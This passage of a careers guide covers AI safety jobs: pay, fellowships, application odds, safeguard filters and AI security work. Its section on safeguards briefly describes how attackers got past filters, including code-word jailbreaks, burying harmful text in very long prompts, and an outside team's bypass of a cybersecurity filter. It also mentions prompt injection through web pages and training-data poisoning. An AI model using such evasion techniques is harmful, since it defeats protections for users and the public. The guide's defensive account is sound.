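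Universities have few research engineering posts, because doctoral students do most of the engineering for their own projects. Those that exist are often temporary, such as the one- to two-year positions that the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley offered research engineers in 2018. Academic groups usually have less computing power than companies, but their staff can expect to publish.

### What research engineers earn

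Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), posted at the end of June, lists a salary of $350,000 to $500,000 a year in San Francisco. An older version of the advert listed $315,000 to $340,000. Staff also receive equity, which could be worth a great deal or very little.

The AI Security Institute pays £65,000 to £145,000 depending on level, and expected to fill its Model Transparency posts at £85,000 to £95,000. It also contributes 28.97% of base salary to a pension. That is roughly £13,000 a year for those posts, because base salary is only about half of their pay.

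| Employer and post | Place | Advertised annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment research engineer or scientist | San Francisco | $350,000–$500,000, plus equity |
| Anthropic, the same post (January 2026) | London | £250,000–£270,000, plus equity |
| AI Security Institute, Model Transparency | London | £85,000–£95,000, plus pension |
| Alan Turing Institute, research associate, fixed term (August 2026) | London | £45,505–£51,465 |

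In London, Anthropic was offering well over twice what the government pays for similar work. The Alan Turing Institute post in the table gives an idea of research pay outside industry and government, though the institute is not a university and the post is not specifically for engineers. 80,000 Hours reports that even small nonprofits offer competitive wages to attract strong people, and guesses that safety research pays less in academia than at companies or nonprofits.

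### Two early guides for engineers

Catherine Olsson, an engineer at the AI research group Google Brain, wrote 80,000 Hours' guide *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018) for programmers who wanted to work on safety. She said that some safety teams would hire a good software engineer with no machine learning experience, and that a good programmer could learn enough for the other engineering jobs in a few months. She recommended that readers spend at least 200 hours building and debugging well-known algorithms, but added that they didn't need to invent anything or read every new paper. She also advised them to ask the team they hoped to join what to study.

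Ziegler was her main example. He had left a doctorate in machine learning at Stanford and was a strong programmer with only basic knowledge of the field. After asking the head of OpenAI's safety team for advice, he spent about six weeks reading papers and reproducing algorithms with a housemate. OpenAI then hired him.

Three years later, Andy Jones's *AI safety needs great engineers* (2021) reported that a lack of engineers was limiting safety work at Anthropic, where Jones worked, and that several other organisations felt the same. GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, had made it possible to study some safety problems by experiment, but the experiments ran on hundreds of thousands or millions of lines of custom software, which few people in the field could manage. Jones said that anyone who could write a substantial new feature for a major machine learning library in a few weeks should apply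 immediately.

Some of this advice still holds. The quickest way to prepare is to practise the exact work an employer needs, and asking the team what to learn saves time. Jones was right that experiments had become engineering problems from the start, so researchers could no longer hand a rough prototype to someone else to tidy up. Employers have since combined the roles of researcher and engineer even further.

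The technical details are out of date. Ziegler practised on video games using the TensorFlow library, while today's employers mostly want experience with large language models. The most outdated claim is that engineers are the main shortage. The shortage is now of senior researchers, and MATS Research found that research taste was the hardest skill to find. Employers still wanted researchers who could run experiments quickly, but they expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years. Six weeks of study would be a poor plan for most applicants now, because Anthropic asks even its engineers for some experience of AI research projects. Jones's test is still a fair measure of programming skill, but passing it no longer makes an interview likely.

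### Three careers without a doctorate

Olsson began a doctorate in computational neuroscience at New York University but found the work solitary and slow. She left with a master's degree, expecting to end up in a dull data science job, but instead joined OpenAI as a software engineer. She then moved to Google Brain and later to Anthropic, according to *AI safety researcher career review*.

Ziegler spent much less time preparing for OpenAI than a doctorate would have taken. Wiblin and Harris suggest that finishing his doctorate might have taken six years. Both Ziegler and Olsson thought that others could do the same. Ziegler also had an offer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment.

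Both, however, had studied computer science at MIT and won places on doctoral programmes, so they were not typical beginners, and 80,000 Hours interviewed them because they had succeeded. Their careers show that an employer will hire a very able person who drops out of a doctorate, but are weak evidence of an average programmer's chances.

Chris Olah has no undergraduate degree, as 80,000 Hours notes, yet he has worked at several leading AI laboratories and directs his own research on what happens inside neural networks. His career shows that research leads don't need doctorates, though it is a poor model for planning a career.

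### Credit and authorship

Engineers can get full credit for research. Jones points out that the GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers. An engineer who designs a test, runs it and writes part of the paper has a strong claim to be near the front of the author list.

People who build shared tools are more likely to be overlooked. A good tool may save ten projects a month of work each, but it isn't the finding that any of them reports. Inspect is an extreme case, because the UK AI Security Institute asks researchers who use it to cite the institute as the author, so the citation names none of the engineers who wrote it.

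An engineer whose best work is private has less to show the next employer. Before accepting a job, it is worth asking how the team decides who is an author, whether authorship includes people who build tools, and whether engineers may publish or describe their work. If all three answers are vague, the engineer will depend heavily on a manager's recommendation.

### From engineer to research lead

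Some engineers go on to lead research, though most leads have a doctorate. The move is easier at some employers than at others. Anthropic has no firm boundary between engineers and researchers. Jones described engineers there who spent weeks studying how models learned and trying out new designs, and a researcher who spent a week rewriting the code that lets programs communicate.

The AI Security Institute's Model Transparency team distinguishes unusually clearly between research scientists and engineers. It requires scientists, but not engineers, to write convincing research proposals, choose productive directions and find flaws in arguments about safety. It also considers people who fall between the two roles. An engineer who hopes to become a lead could practise the skills required of scientists.

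The main obstacle is that engineers who run other people's experiments get little practice in choosing their own. An engineer can spend three years getting better and faster at answering questions without finding out whether their own questions are any good. The problem is worse when all of a team's experiments depend on one engineer's software, because the team then has a strong reason to keep that engineer working on it. Senior researchers could help by criticising engineers' ideas, but they have the least time.

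It is also hard to prove one is ready. Employers told MATS Research that a three-month project is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision. A longer record of small decisions is better evidence. The engineer in the file example could propose the follow-up experiment, predict its result, and run it in a spare week. If several such proposals turn out well, the lead has a reason to let the engineer choose the next project.

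## Research assistant posts and paid fellowships

A research assistant holds a junior, usually temporary post supporting one researcher or group, and at first has even less say than a research engineer over what the group studies. A fellowship is a paid, fixed-term programme in which a newcomer does a project under a mentor and usually helps to choose it. Most of these positions last a year or less, so applicants have to consider what a position could lead to as well as the work itself.

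### What assistants do in technical research

In an advert that closed in June 2026, the AI Security Institute sought a *Research Assistant* for a team that studies how AI systems influence people. The assistant helps research scientists design and run studies, many of them randomised trials.

Suppose the team wants to know whether a flattering chatbot is more persuasive than a blunt one. The assistant might write the questionnaire, recruit 2,000 people online, and set up the software that randomly assigns each person to a chatbot. Afterwards the assistant prepares the data, which is dull work, but mistakes in it can easily ruin the result. If people who dislike flattery tend to quit halfway and the assistant deletes every unfinished conversation, most of the flattering chatbot's remaining users will be people who enjoyed it, and it will look more persuasive than it is.

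Ten answers from one person are not independent of each other, and neither are four wordings of one test case, so the assistant's analysis needs a statistical model that allows for this. The institute asks applicants for strong knowledge of such models, coding skill and experience of running experiments on people.

Another common task is replication, running a published experiment again to see whether the result holds. It is a good first task because the assistant knows what number to expect. If a different number comes out, the assistant has to find out whether they made a mistake, they used a newer version of the model, or the original result was fragile.

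Some assistants do much more than support work. The *Full-Time Research Assistant Position (E13, 100%) in Reasoning Models and AI Safety* at the University of Bonn's mAI Alignment Lab involves training models to split a hard task into easier parts that a small, trustworthy model can do. The assistant designs and runs the experiments and writes up the results, much as a first-year doctoral student would.

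### What assistants do in policy research

Policy assistants mostly read, interview people and write drafts. Suppose a think tank wants to recommend how AI companies should report serious accidents to the government. The assistant might start by reviewing the literature on how aviation and medicine handle accident reports, noting who has to report in each, how quickly, and what happens to those who don't.

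Documents often leave out how a system works in practice, so the next step is to interview people who have run one. The assistant finds them, drafts the questions, and asks each person whether the think tank may quote them. Then the assistant drafts a memo, which the supervisor will probably cut from twelve pages to two. Deciding what an official needs to know is the hardest part of the job, and assistants learn it mainly by seeing what the supervisor cuts.

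The State of AI Report's *Research Assistant* post was almost entirely reading and drafting. The assistant helped produce the 2026 edition of the report, an annual review of the whole AI field, by writing short analyses of papers, policy and industry trends.

### Pay and length

Pay varies widely, even among posts with the same title. The Keep AI Safe Foundation, a Boston nonprofit concerned with children's safety, has an entry-level *Research Assistant* post that pays by the hour and requires a four-year degree. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, advertised a full-time assistant post on AI and work, which gives an idea of policy pay although it is not a safety job.

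| Employer | Length and hours | Advertised pay |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, London | 6 months, full- or part-time | £65,000–£75,000 a year |
| mAI Alignment Lab, Bonn | 12 months, full-time | Grade E13 on the German public pay scale |
| Keep AI Safe Foundation, Boston | 15–30 hours a week | $30–$35 an hour |
| State of AI Report, remote | About 30 days between July and September | Up to $3,000 in total |
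| American Enterprise Institute, Washington | Full-time | $50,000–$54,000 a year |

The annual figure for the AI Security Institute is a little misleading, since six months' full-time work pays only £32,500 to £37,500. The State of AI Report paid at most about $100 a day, if each of the 30 days was a full working day. An eight-hour day at the Keep AI Safe Foundation would pay $240 to $280.

Students can find smaller jobs. The University of Stuttgart's *Student Research Assistant* post involves 20 hours a month with an AI safety group and requires excellent English, some knowledge of language models and agents, and experience with Python. The pay for 20 hours a month isn't enough to live on, but a student can find out whether they like the work without committing much time.

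### Preparation for a doctorate, or a job in itself

Some assistant posts are meant to lead to a doctorate, and economists call this kind of job a "predoc". The Bonn lab may provide further funding towards a PhD, depending on the assistant's performance and the money available. The AI Security Institute says its post particularly suits people who want a research career, such as recent master's graduates and early-stage PhD students, and assistants there may have the chance to be an author or even lead author of papers.

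A research assistant post is worth taking at modest pay if it produces what doctoral programmes look for. 80,000 Hours thinks applicants to a top-20 machine learning programme probably need something like a first-author paper at a workshop and a third-author paper at a major conference. An assistant who spends a year cleaning data for other people's papers, and is only thanked in the acknowledgements, is not much closer to meeting that standard.

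Other posts are simply jobs. One role at the State of AI Report was to help with a single publication, and it closed afterwards. Pay matters more to someone who doesn't want a doctorate, and so does whether the employer has a more senior post they could be promoted to.

GovAI, a London organisation that studies how governments and companies should manage AI, has posts that fall between a research assistant job and a fellowship. It hires Research Scholars on 12-month contracts that it does not renew, though they may apply for longer-term jobs there. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it supported 15 scholars in 2025 and offered three former scholars more permanent roles. Others left for the UK AI Security Institute, Microsoft and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

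### Four fellowships

MATS runs one of the best-known fellowships, with seven tracks ranging from experiments on models to policy and biosecurity. The *Autumn 2026* programme ran for ten weeks in Berkeley and London. Fellows could expect at least an hour a week with a mentor, but the amount and kind of help varied a lot. At the Alignment Research Center, two or three hours a week was not uncommon. One biosecurity mentor offered two half-hour meetings a week on strategy but would not debug code.

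In the Anthropic Fellows programme, Anthropic's researchers pitch project ideas, and each fellow chooses one and shapes it with a mentor. Fellows aim to produce a public result, usually a paper. Not all of them work on safety in the narrow sense. USC Viterbi's *Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists separate tracks for security, reinforcement learning, the performance of machine learning systems, and economics and policy.

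Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs the Astra Fellowship. In its *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, fellows do machine learning research with a host organisation and meet weekly with a mentor and a research manager, who helps them plan and finish the project. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* page also describes a stream for strategy and governance.

GovAI runs similar fellowships in AI governance. In the *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, fellows spend two weeks exploring the field before choosing a topic with a supervisor's help. They may produce anything from a journal article to an op-ed. The *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* pays more but is open only to people who already have the right to work in the United States.

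| Programme | Length | Pay | Whom it admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10–12 weeks | $19,200 in winter 2027, plus housing and meals | Adults of any background, including undergraduates |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week for cohorts starting in May and July 2026 | Strong Python programmers; no PhD, papers or machine learning experience needed |
| Astra, empirical stream | September 2026 to February 2027 | $8,400 a month | Strong Python programmers who know the basics of machine learning and AI safety |
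| GovAI, research track | 3 months | £12,000 in London, $21,000 in Washington | Mostly people with graduate study, research or policy experience; no fixed degree requirement |

Anthropic pays about twice as much per week as Astra, and its London rate is more than twice GovAI's. The three technical programmes also pay for computing, which a newcomer working alone would struggle to afford. Astra gives its empirical fellows up to $15,000 worth a month.

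The main MATS programme lasts ten weeks, which is very little time for research, so the extension may matter more. It lasts 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of fellows who applied for it in recent cohorts got it. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* lists the extension stipend as $7,680 a month.

### What fellows do next

The programmes report strong results for their participants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a spring 2026 review of published evidence, cites MATS's claim that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety. Constellation reports the same for over 80% of Astra's first cohort. More than 35% of Anthropic's fellows later joined the company full-time to work on safety, and over 65% have published work from the fellowship. About 60% of GovAI's alumni were in a longer-term AI governance role a year later.

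These percentages measure different things. GovAI counts only settled jobs in governance, so a former fellow who is studying for a master's or doing technical safety research falls into the other 40%. Astra's figure covers only its first cohort, though there have been others since.

Newer fellows may also be finding it harder to get work in the field. MATS now says that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security. If a third of those alumni took part in 2025, and MATS counted the same way both times, then only 65% of the 2025 fellows were working in the field. But they have had less time to find jobs, and MATS may have changed what it counts as work in the field.

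In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay collected the profiles of 647 current fellows and alumni of nine fellowships and estimated that about 80% of alumni were still in AI safety. But he found people through LinkedIn, where those who left the field have less reason to mention a safety fellowship. He also used no formal definition of working in AI safety, and he describes the figure as a rough indication.

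Even an accurate figure wouldn't show how much a fellowship helps, because a programme that picks the best few per cent of applicants would see many of them get good jobs if it taught them nothing. The fairest comparison would be between fellows and applicants who only just missed a place. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that a 2024 MATS report pointed to a large effect on fellows' careers, but Clay regards the effect of fellowships in general as an open question.

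Past placement rates are also a poor guide because there are now so many fellows. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish technical research fellowships in 2026, while the whole field employs only a few thousand. Some of those fellows will already have jobs or go on to doctorates, but the field would have to grow extremely fast to hire 80% of the rest.

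### The odds of getting in

According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The acceptance rate at MATS fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025 and took 81 fellows, or less than 0.5%.

Suppose someone applies to eight programmes and has a 3% chance at each. If the decisions are independent, the chance of eight rejections is 0.97⁸, or about 78%, which leaves a 22% chance of at least one offer.

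Programmes' decisions are not independent, though. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* points out that programmes often look for very similar skills, so whatever put off one selector will probably put off the next. Some programmes also share evidence. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025), an applicant's log of seven applications, reports that Astra reused the references and coding score yeedrag had supplied to MATS, so a lukewarm reference would have counted against yeedrag twice.

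The average chance of acceptance would still be 3% if one applicant in ten were strong and had a 21% chance at each programme, while the other nine each had a 1% chance.

| Applicants | Chance at each programme | Chance of at least one offer from eight |
|---|---|---|
| All alike | 3% | 22% |
| Strong (one in ten) | 21% | 85% |
| Others (nine in ten) | 1% | 8% |
| Strong and others together | 3% on average | 15% |

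The overall chance drops from 22% to 15%, but hardly anyone's own chance is close to either number. Strong applicants would be wrong to give up because of the 3%, while most of the others would be rejected all eight times. Rejections also help applicants judge which group they belong to. In this example, someone who didn't know would start with a 10% chance of being strong, and eight rejections would lower that to about 2%.

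*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that even the best ways of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well, and that reviewers facing thousands of applications have little time for each. One applicant, yeedrag, got a perfect score on MATS's coding test but no offer, and knew of people who got in with much lower scores.

Applicants therefore learn more from how far they got than from whether they were rejected. yeedrag believed that ERA, another fellowship, put about 3% of applicants through to its final round and made offers to 1%. If so, a finalist had roughly a one-in-three chance, so someone who keeps reaching final rounds has good reason to continue, while someone who never gets past the first form would probably do better spending the time on a project. MATS says it regularly accepts people who have applied many times before.

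Acceptance rates also count people who never finish applying. MATS accepted 4.3% of all applicants in summer 2025, and about 7% of those who completed every stage.

yeedrag ended up with three offers, including one from ERA and one from Astra, and accepted Astra's. This was no typical applicant. yeedrag had already written a first-author conference paper and done research on attacking AI systems during an internship. The seven applications took about 61 hours, 22 of them for MATS, so eight would take around 70 hours at the same rate. That is a reasonable price for a good chance at a fellowship, but a high one for an 8% chance.

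### How much research ability these posts require

Most fellowships require research ability, even though somebody more senior is in charge. A small student job like the one in Stuttgart requires little or no research ability, so it may suit people who doubt theirs.

MATS gives applicants to its empirical track one or two tests of research taste and technical skill before any mentor sees their application. One Astra applicant, yeedrag, had five hours to take a research topic, form hypotheses, run experiments and prepare a 30-minute presentation. GovAI looks for people who can judge which research directions are worthwhile and feasible. Anthropic doesn't ask for a PhD or papers, and it cares much more about the ability to carry out research than about credentials.

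These programmes test whether someone can do a small piece of research well, which is much less demanding than setting a team's agenda. A good programmer who has never published could pass. But a fellow who has to shape a project in the first few weeks needs more research taste than an assistant whose supervisor provides the plan.

A few programmes admit people for other strengths. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* is for people with experience in fields such as communications, operations, events and fundraising. It pays £12,000, the same as the research track. Past fellows have organised events, managed policy projects and built software for internal use. In autumn 2026 MATS opened a track for people who want to found organisations or help the field grow.

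### When a post goes wrong

The most obvious danger is an absent mentor. A mentor who meets a fellow for an hour a week gives only ten hours over a ten-week fellowship, so three missed meetings are a serious loss. Missed meetings do the most damage early on. *Applying to MATS* describes fellows spending their first weeks rethinking their project and working out what good progress looks like. A fellow who learns in week six that the research question was poor has only a month left to work on another. MATS and Astra provide research managers who may notice the problem sooner, but an assistant in a small university group may have nobody else to ask.

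Even an attentive supervisor can give an assistant nothing but chores. Someone has to label transcripts and follow up with survey participants, and a few weeks of this work teaches an assistant what the data are like. After six months, though, the assistant may be no better at research and have little to show the next employer. A fair sign of progress is that the assistant has begun to make small decisions, such as which check to run next, and is told when those decisions were wrong.

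People can also move from one short contract to another without getting a permanent job. Someone could spend three months at GovAI as a fellow, six months at the AI Security Institute as an assistant, and a year back at GovAI as a scholar, and still have no permanent job after 21 months. Of the 647 people in Clay's data, 72 did another fellowship afterwards, including one in five of those from ERA. A second fellowship can make sense for someone who needs more than three months to change careers. Someone on a third may lack something that employers want and fellowships don't provide.

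Before accepting a post, it helps to talk to the last two or three people who held it, including some the supervisor didn't suggest. They know how often the supervisor turned up, what they finished, and whether their names went on the papers. Applicants can also usefully ask the supervisor what the first month's work would be and what happens if the project fails.

Applicants should also ask when the employer will decide about renewal, because a decision in the last two weeks of a contract comes too late to arrange another post. Applications for fellowships starting in January 2027 closed on 12 July for GovAI's applied track and on 6 September for MATS. Anyone whose contract ends in December may therefore have to start applying in June.

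## Production engineering and information security

Production engineers build safeguards into AI systems that the public uses. They usually start with an idea that researchers have already tested, such as a filter that recognises requests for help with a cyberattack. The researchers may have shown that the filter works on a few thousand test prompts, but the engineer has to make it work on millions of conversations a day without slowing the product down, turning away ordinary users or making the model worse at something else.

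Information security staff protect the same systems from theft and intrusion. AI companies asked for security skills in 48.7% of their postings on the 80,000 Hours job board.

### One model with a hundred requirements

Rohin Shah, who heads Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, explained the difficulty in an interview that Wiblin recorded for 80,000 Hours in December 2025. A company has to produce a single set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. The model has to follow instructions, behave safely, run fast and speak many languages, and Shah guessed there were about 100 such requirements. A change meant to improve one of them tends to affect others in unexpected ways.

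Suppose a safety team writes 5,000 conversations in which the model refuses to help stalkers, and adds them to the training data. The model may get better at refusing stalkers but worse at helping people find old school friends. The team could anticipate that problem and test for it, but the model might also get worse at arithmetic, for no obvious reason. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, Shah says his team sometimes can't use a dataset because it harms something totally unrelated. He would be fairly convinced by a dataset that clearly improved one measure and left three other obvious ones unharmed.

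Filters that run outside the model are easier to change because they don't alter its weights. Engineers can target them at a specific problem and update them after release, though Shah warned that they can't solve everything. He also warned against safeguards that involve many teams, such as one that reads the model's internal workings and also changes the software around it.

### A filter for rare misuse

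Suppose a company's model has 10 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Engineers have a filter that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It will catch 950 harmful conversations and flag 49,995 harmless ones, so the share of its alarms that are right is

950 / (950 + 49,995) ≈ 1.9%.

The filter seems very accurate, yet more than 98 of every 100 alarms are false, because only one conversation in 10,000 is harmful.

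| Per day | 0.5% of harmless conversations flagged | 0.05% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations caught | 950 | 950 |
| Harmful conversations missed | 50 | 50 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 49,995 | About 5,000 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 1.9% | 16% |

The engineers first have to decide what should happen after an alarm. Banning every flagged user would be unreasonable. If people review the alarms and each reviewer can read 200 conversations a day, the company needs about 255 reviewers at the higher false-alarm rate and 30 at the lower one. The filter could also pass flagged requests to a weaker model. False alarms would then annoy users less, but those users would still get worse answers.

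Reducing false alarms matters far more here than catching a few more harmful conversations. A filter that caught 99% of harmful conversations would find 40 more a day, but still less than 2% of the conversations it flagged would be harmful. So the engineers should collect harmless conversations that look harmful, such as a nurse asking about overdoses, and train the filter to let them through.

They can also add a slower, more accurate second check. Suppose it confirms 95% of the harmful conversations it receives and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless ones. About 902 harmful and 1,000 harmless conversations would remain flagged, so nearly half of the final alarms would be correct. If each second check costs as much as answering the user, checking every conversation would double the bill, but checking only the flagged ones would add about 0.5%. The second check would also miss about 48 harmful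 conversations that the first had caught. These estimates are optimistic if both checks tend to wrongly flag the same harmless requests.

Estimating the filter's 95% figure to within 3 points takes about 200 harmful conversations, and finding that many at random would mean labelling 2 million. Engineers therefore have to write attacks themselves or hire people to do it, and real attackers may behave differently. After launch, someone has to watch for sudden rises in alarms, since a popular new game about poisoners could double them overnight.

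### How companies have built such filters

Anthropic's filters went through much the same stages. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. On the invented traffic above, the higher refusal rate would mean about 38,000 extra refusals a day.

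The first version checked users' requests and the model's answers separately, so attackers could hide a dangerous chemical behind a code name such as "food flavouring". Anthropic replaced the two filters with one that checked both sides of the conversation together. This cut successful jailbreaks by more than half in tests with human attackers, but it needed 50% more computing. Anthropic then added a first screen that used very little computing and passed only suspicious conversations to the main filter. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the finished system used one-fortieth of the computing needed to run the main filter on everything. It refused 0.05% of harmless requests in a month of real use and added about 1% to the computing required.

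*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work to deploy a known kind of misuse detector in Gemini, Google's main model. The detector, called a probe, is a small program that reads the calculations the model is already making, so it takes very little extra computing power. However, probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones.

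One cause was that the probes averaged their scores over every word, so a harmful sentence hidden in 300 pages of code barely changed the average. The team designed probes that use the highest scores instead. Training on long prompts would also have helped, but it cost more than ten times as much. They found that a probe that passed less than 10% of cases to a language model missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone. But the new designs did little to stop attackers who kept adjusting their prompts until one worked.

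Speed matters too. *Exstill* (2026) describes how OpenAI uses small, fast filters to choose what its slower Safety Reasoner examines, and sometimes runs the Safety Reasoner without making the user wait. It notes that nearly every such saving in time or computing makes something else worse. For example, a check that finishes after the user has read the answer can lead to a ban but can't prevent the harm.

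Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with crude filters that sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model, rather than hold it back for weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff then improved the filter. They rewrote the rules on what to block, asked experts to criticise them, produced new training examples, retrained the filter, and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. In tests, the new filter sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model.

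After Amazon researchers found a way round Anthropic's cybersecurity filter, the company trained a replacement that blocked their technique in more than 99% of cases but flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later reported that false alarms in cybersecurity had fallen by 60%, partly because the company had decided to let the new model search for software flaws. A fall in false alarms can therefore come from a looser rule as well as a better filter, and an engineer who reports such a figure should separate the two effects.

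### Whether outsiders can get production jobs

Shah said his team increasingly needed people who "just want to do the obvious thing and land it" (get it into the product), rather than find the ideal solution and write a paper about it. The team had plenty of ideas and found it harder to implement them, so it wanted more software engineering relative to machine learning research than it had a year or two earlier. Shah still valued research taste, because someone who installs a safeguard also has to build a good test of it and avoid tuning the safeguard to pass that test. In its 2026 hiring post, Google DeepMind said it expected a growing share of the team's effort to go into implementation.

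MATS Research's interviews from the same months were less encouraging for programmers outside the company. AI companies treat safety research and implementation as separate tracks, and they fill implementation posts largely from their own engineers, who already know the company's systems and standards. Outsiders can't study the work, and it takes senior software skills that people usually develop over years in industry.

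Both accounts are probably right. Shah was describing what his team needed, while MATS's interviewees were describing where companies find such people. A manager who needs someone to change a huge codebase without breaking it will prefer a colleague who has worked in it for three years. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams. A month would have been too short to recruit and train that many outsiders.

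Some production posts are open to outsiders, though. In early 2025, Google DeepMind invited strong software engineers with some machine learning background to apply to its safety team. Anthropic's advert *[Pipeline] Software Engineer, Safeguards Labs* is for engineers to turn prototypes into reliable safeguards. Applicants need a record of building and running production systems, but only a working familiarity with language models. Anthropic's *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) offers $350,000 to $500,000 a year for work on detecting misuse, from single violations to coordinated attacks.

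An engineer who has spent six years running fraud detection at a bank should therefore apply directly. Fraud is also rare, and the bank loses customers when it blocks honest ones. A recent graduate has much weaker prospects, and a three-month fellowship won't change that, because fellows rarely work on a large live system. MATS's interviewees suggested giving fellows access to big shared codebases for this reason. Until that happens, an ordinary software job at a company with many users is probably better preparation than another research project.

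Another route is to join an AI company as a general engineer and transfer later. Fable 5 shows that transfers happen but that the company chooses when. Someone could spend years working on products while waiting for a transfer, so it is worth asking in the interview how many people have recently moved to safety teams. Another consideration is whether the first job might do harm.

Launching a filter also requires people who don't write its code. Anthropic has advertised for a programme manager to coordinate launches, record computing needs and hand filters over to the engineers who will maintain them. The company wants several years' experience managing complex machine learning launches and some background in AI safety or in keeping online services safe.

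### What information security staff protect

Filters outside the model work only while the company controls the weights. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the filters, and the company could not stop them by banning an account. Fable 5 is an especially clear example of this danger because it shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic gives only to selected partners for defensive work.

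Suppose an attacker tricks a researcher into revealing a password. The first defence is to limit what the researcher's account can do. If the account can send questions to the model but can't read the files that hold the weights, the attacker can't use it to copy the weights. Short-lived passwords and keys help too, because a stolen one soon stops working.

The next job is to detect the intrusion. A detection engineer writes rules that flag suspicious behaviour, such as an account that normally runs small experiments copying enormous files at three in the morning. False alarms are a problem here, as they are for the misuse filter, because break-ins are even rarer than misuse. A rule that flagged every large copy at night would overwhelm the team with alerts about legitimate backups.

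If the alarm is real, the people on duty have to cut off the account, isolate the affected machines without destroying evidence, work out what the attacker reached, and then fix the weakness.

AI agents may also need watching. Shah plans to treat a company's own agents like employees it doesn't fully trust. Each agent would have its own identity, start with few permissions and have to justify any others it requested. At the time of the interview, Google DeepMind's security team was hiring engineers to build such controls.

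Tight security slows research, but nobody knows exactly by how much. Engineers on Anthropic's Security Labs team run experiments of about six months to find out. In one, they measure how much productivity falls in a mock research environment under extreme isolation. Another tests whether researchers can work without direct access to the model weights. The engineers work alongside the research teams and record where the work breaks down.

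### Security adverts and pay

Anthropic's security posts, like its research posts, require only a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. The most senior post, *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* (Anthropic, 2026), also requires at least eight years of software engineering, deep security expertise, and a record of leading complex security projects. Anthropic's *Security Labs Engineer* requires seven years of experience, including some on prototypes or applied research. The detection and response post, *Security Engineer* (Anthropic, 2025), has lower requirements, and Anthropic (2026) has also advertised a senior post one level below the staff engineer.

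| Anthropic post | Experience | Annual salary |
|---|---|---|
| Staff+ software security engineer | 8+ years, with deep security expertise | $405,000–$485,000 |
| Security Labs engineer | 7+ years in software or security | $405,000–$485,000 |
| Senior software security engineer | Less senior than the staff post | $320,000–$405,000 |
| Detection and response engineer | 3+ years in software, "and/or" 5+ years in detection, incident response or threat hunting | $300,000–$405,000 |

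These are American salaries at one very rich company. Government bodies almost certainly pay much less for security, as they do for research engineering.

### Routes in from ordinary security jobs

Anthropic's *Security Engineer, Detection & Response* post is the most natural choice for someone who already investigates intrusions at a bank, hospital or software company. Five years of that work appears to be enough without a separate career in software, although Anthropic also lists strong skills in Python and in querying databases. Automating part of one's present job is good preparation, because the duties include building tools with language models.

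Penetration testers, who are hired to break into systems, can move into application security, where Anthropic pays $300,000 to $405,000. For this work, Anthropic lists experience with penetration testing and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), and familiarity with attacks specific to AI, such as hiding instructions in a web page that an agent will read or corrupting a model's training data. An experienced tester could learn the basics of these attacks in a few months of evening study.

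Anthropic has also opened a programme on HackerOne, a site where outsiders report security flaws, for people who find ways round Fable 5's cybersecurity filters. A good report is evidence of skill that doesn't depend on a degree or contacts.

Engineers who manage cloud systems, passwords and access rights can aim for the senior software posts. For Security Labs, Anthropic also values experience with classified networks, industrial control systems and financial trading systems, which must all keep running under strict isolation. People who are good at organising can consider programme management, since Anthropic has advertised for someone to coordinate the security work that its Responsible Scaling Policy requires.

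Beginners have fewer options. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found very few programmes that train people for AI security, although the Anthropic Fellows programme has a security track. Most people will have to learn security in an ordinary job first.

### AI-assisted attack and defence

AI has become very good at finding software flaws. Ars Technica reported in April 2026 that Mozilla had used Anthropic's Mythos Preview to find 271 previously unknown flaws in Firefox. An earlier Anthropic model had found 22. By June, Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

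This increases demand for security staff in the short run, because attackers will get similar tools and every flaw a defender's model finds still needs a fix that doesn't break the product. Anthropic's response to the Fable 5 bypass also created work. The company announced a team to monitor jailbreak reports day and night, and others to work with the US government on security.

AI could eventually reduce the demand for security specialists. Security Labs is testing AI that finds flaws, repairs them and monitors for unusual behaviour, which covers much of what junior security staff now do. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* therefore treats the future need for these specialists as uncertain and calls for a good forecast.

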